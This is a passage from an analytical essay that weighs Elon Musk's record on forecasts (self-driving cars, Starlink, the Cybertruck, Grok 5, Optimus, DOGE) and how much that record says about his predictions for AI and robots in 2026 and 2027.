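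Musk's longer forecasts have sometimes held up better. In October 2014 he thought that by 2023 a person could get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at the destination. Passengers can now do this in Tesla's robotaxis in eight cities, roughly three years late, so it took about 1.3 times as long as he predicted. That forecast was more accurate than the shorter ones he replaced it with. Starlink, which he expected to take five years, overran by a similar proportion. Mars is an exception. In 2014 he hoped the first people would get there in 10 to 12 years (WTOP, 2024), and by March 2022 he had moved the date to 2029.

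Journalists also report failures more eagerly than successes. Musk guessed in September 2015 that a Tesla Model S could travel 1,000 kilometres on one charge by 2017. A group of Italian owners drove one 1,078 kilometres in August 2017, at a steady low speed, but WTOP lists the prediction among his failures and says he missed "by a country mile". Articles about Musk's deadlines also seldom mention that the Model Y came eight months early.

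The ratio also doesn't measure the quality or price of what arrives. When Tesla began delivering the Cybertruck, it listed the cheapest version at $60,990 instead of the $39,900 it had announced. A humanoid robot that only assisted surgeons in 2033 would not fulfil Musk's forecast.

### Late but often right

Musk's defenders point out that he has done several things that experts said he could not. On the podcast, Diamandis recalled that people in the space industry thought Starlink would never get the radio frequencies it needed, and that traditional aerospace companies did not believe in reusing the Falcon 9. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Musk replied that about 9,000 Starlink satellites were in orbit and that Falcon 9 boosters had flown again more than 500 times. Diamandis is a friend of Musk's, but outsiders can verify both achievements. An investor who had rejected Musk's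 goals as well as his dates would have been badly wrong about the goals.

Tesla's pay plans for Musk are also evidence in his favour, because the board wrote the targets down in advance and gave him ten years. Fortune (2016) reported that he had reached 12 of the 20 milestones in a 2012 plan. A 2018 plan required him to raise Tesla's market value to $650 billion, about 12 times what it was then, and the company first passed that value within three years. Tully (2025), in *Elon Musk delivered on Tesla’s ‘mission impossible’ goals before*, credits him for this but considers the targets in his newest pay plan "even more delusional". Share prices depend partly on investors' enthusiasm, so the milestones for factories and cars are better evidence of his ability to deliver than those for market value.

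Musk has told Tesla staff, "My predictions have a pretty good track record," according to The Independent's report on a WIRED history of his promises. That overstates his record on dates, though it is more defensible as a claim about which technologies would work. Scott Bessent meant something similar when he called Musk "normally early".

Musk's defenders can be as selective as his critics. In 2013 Musk proposed the hyperloop, a system of passenger pods travelling through tubes at close to the speed of sound. Hyperloop One, a company that tried to build it, shut down in 2023, according to WTOP. Both sides tend to forget abandoned ideas like this one, because nobody celebrates them or can calculate a slip ratio for them.

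The best recent argument for taking Musk's AI dates seriously is that AI advanced much faster in mathematics in 2026 than most sceptics had expected. Someone who automatically doubled or tripled the timeline of every AI forecast would have predicted this progress too late.

### Cars, rockets and everything else

Musk's record is weakest as evidence about AI software, because much of the progress does not depend on him. OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than his own company, produced the leading results in mathematics. His predictions barely affect the case for or against very capable AI by 2030, and what the models can do is better evidence for judging that date.

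Software can be late as well as hardware. Tesla's self-driving system, the most famous of Musk's delays, is largely software. Errors matter more in driving than in mathematical AI. A mathematical AI can fail on most problems and still produce historic results by solving the rest, whereas a car that failed on even one trip in a thousand would be unusable. Surgery is much more like driving in this respect.

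Musk's record is directly relevant to robots because Tesla has to design the machine, find suppliers and expand production, as it did with its vehicles. Its targets for Optimus have already slipped, as its vehicle targets did. Experience could help, since Tesla knows more about mass production than it did in 2017 and the Cybercab was on time. But the Cybercab is a car, and Tesla has never made a medical device, so a ratio based on its vehicles may be too optimistic for a robot surgeon.

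Musk's savings advice depends on a forecast about the whole economy, and he has hardly any record of making such forecasts. Two of his predictions outside engineering went badly. On 19 March 2020 he wrote that, based on current trends, the United States would probably have close to zero new COVID-19 cases by the end of April. Daily cases had passed 20,000 by then, according to The Next Web. This error casts some doubt on his case for robots, which rests on his reading of exponential growth.

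The cost-cutting department DOGE aimed to cut federal spending by $1 trillion, and Musk later estimated that he had cut $160 billion, or 16% of the goal. Fortune reported that DOGE had overstated its progress, so the true share was probably lower. Musk said that further progress depended on how much pain the cabinet and Congress were willing to take. Treasury cheques for everyone would also depend on Congress, and more work from his engineers could not overcome its reluctance.

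Two bad forecasts are too few to calculate anything from. Applying the ratios for cars and rockets to the "10 or 20 years" in which Musk expects savings to stop mattering would give a date between about 2049 and 2089, a range too wide to help a saver. The calculation also assumes that abundance will arrive, only late. It might come sooner through someone else's AI, or a government might never distribute it.

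### What Musk promised for 2026

Musk also predicted on the podcast that Grok 5, the next major version of his company's AI model, would be released in the first quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) shows that the company, now called SpaceXAI, was still on version 4.6 on 12 August. Musk had promised Grok 5 in about three months, and nearly eight had passed by then, so the slip ratio is at least 2.6.

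Musk expected the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis to reach a gigawatt by mid-January and 1.5 gigawatts around April. In January he announced that the gigawatt cluster was running. Researchers at Epoch AI disagreed because they had concluded from satellite images that the site did not yet have enough cooling for that much hardware. If they were right, Musk's mid-January prediction was wrong, even though he made it less than a month ahead and his own company was equipping the site.

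Musk was more careful about the Optimus factory in Austin, saying only that "we might have" the new building a year later. The factory is still under construction, but his prediction could still come true by 22 December, since a finished shell with no machines inside would arguably satisfy it.

Diamandis predicted that 2026 would feel like the future, with humanoid robots moving around and Cybercabs on the streets, and Musk agreed that this would happen by the end of the year. They were right about the Cybercab, which Tesla began using for paid rides in Austin in September. By the end of October, it made up half of the robotaxi fleet in Texas. Musk was also right to be cautious about a flight to Mars by the end of 2026. When Diamandis asked about one, Musk called it a "low probability" shot and "somewhat of a distraction", and SpaceX does not appear to have attempted it.

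If the hosts return on 22 December as planned, one of the three years Musk gave Optimus to surpass the best surgeons will be over. They could ask him what the robot must be able to do by December 2027 for his deadline to remain realistic, such as removing a gallbladder from a live pig without help. A public answer would let anyone check the robot's progress a year before the deadline.
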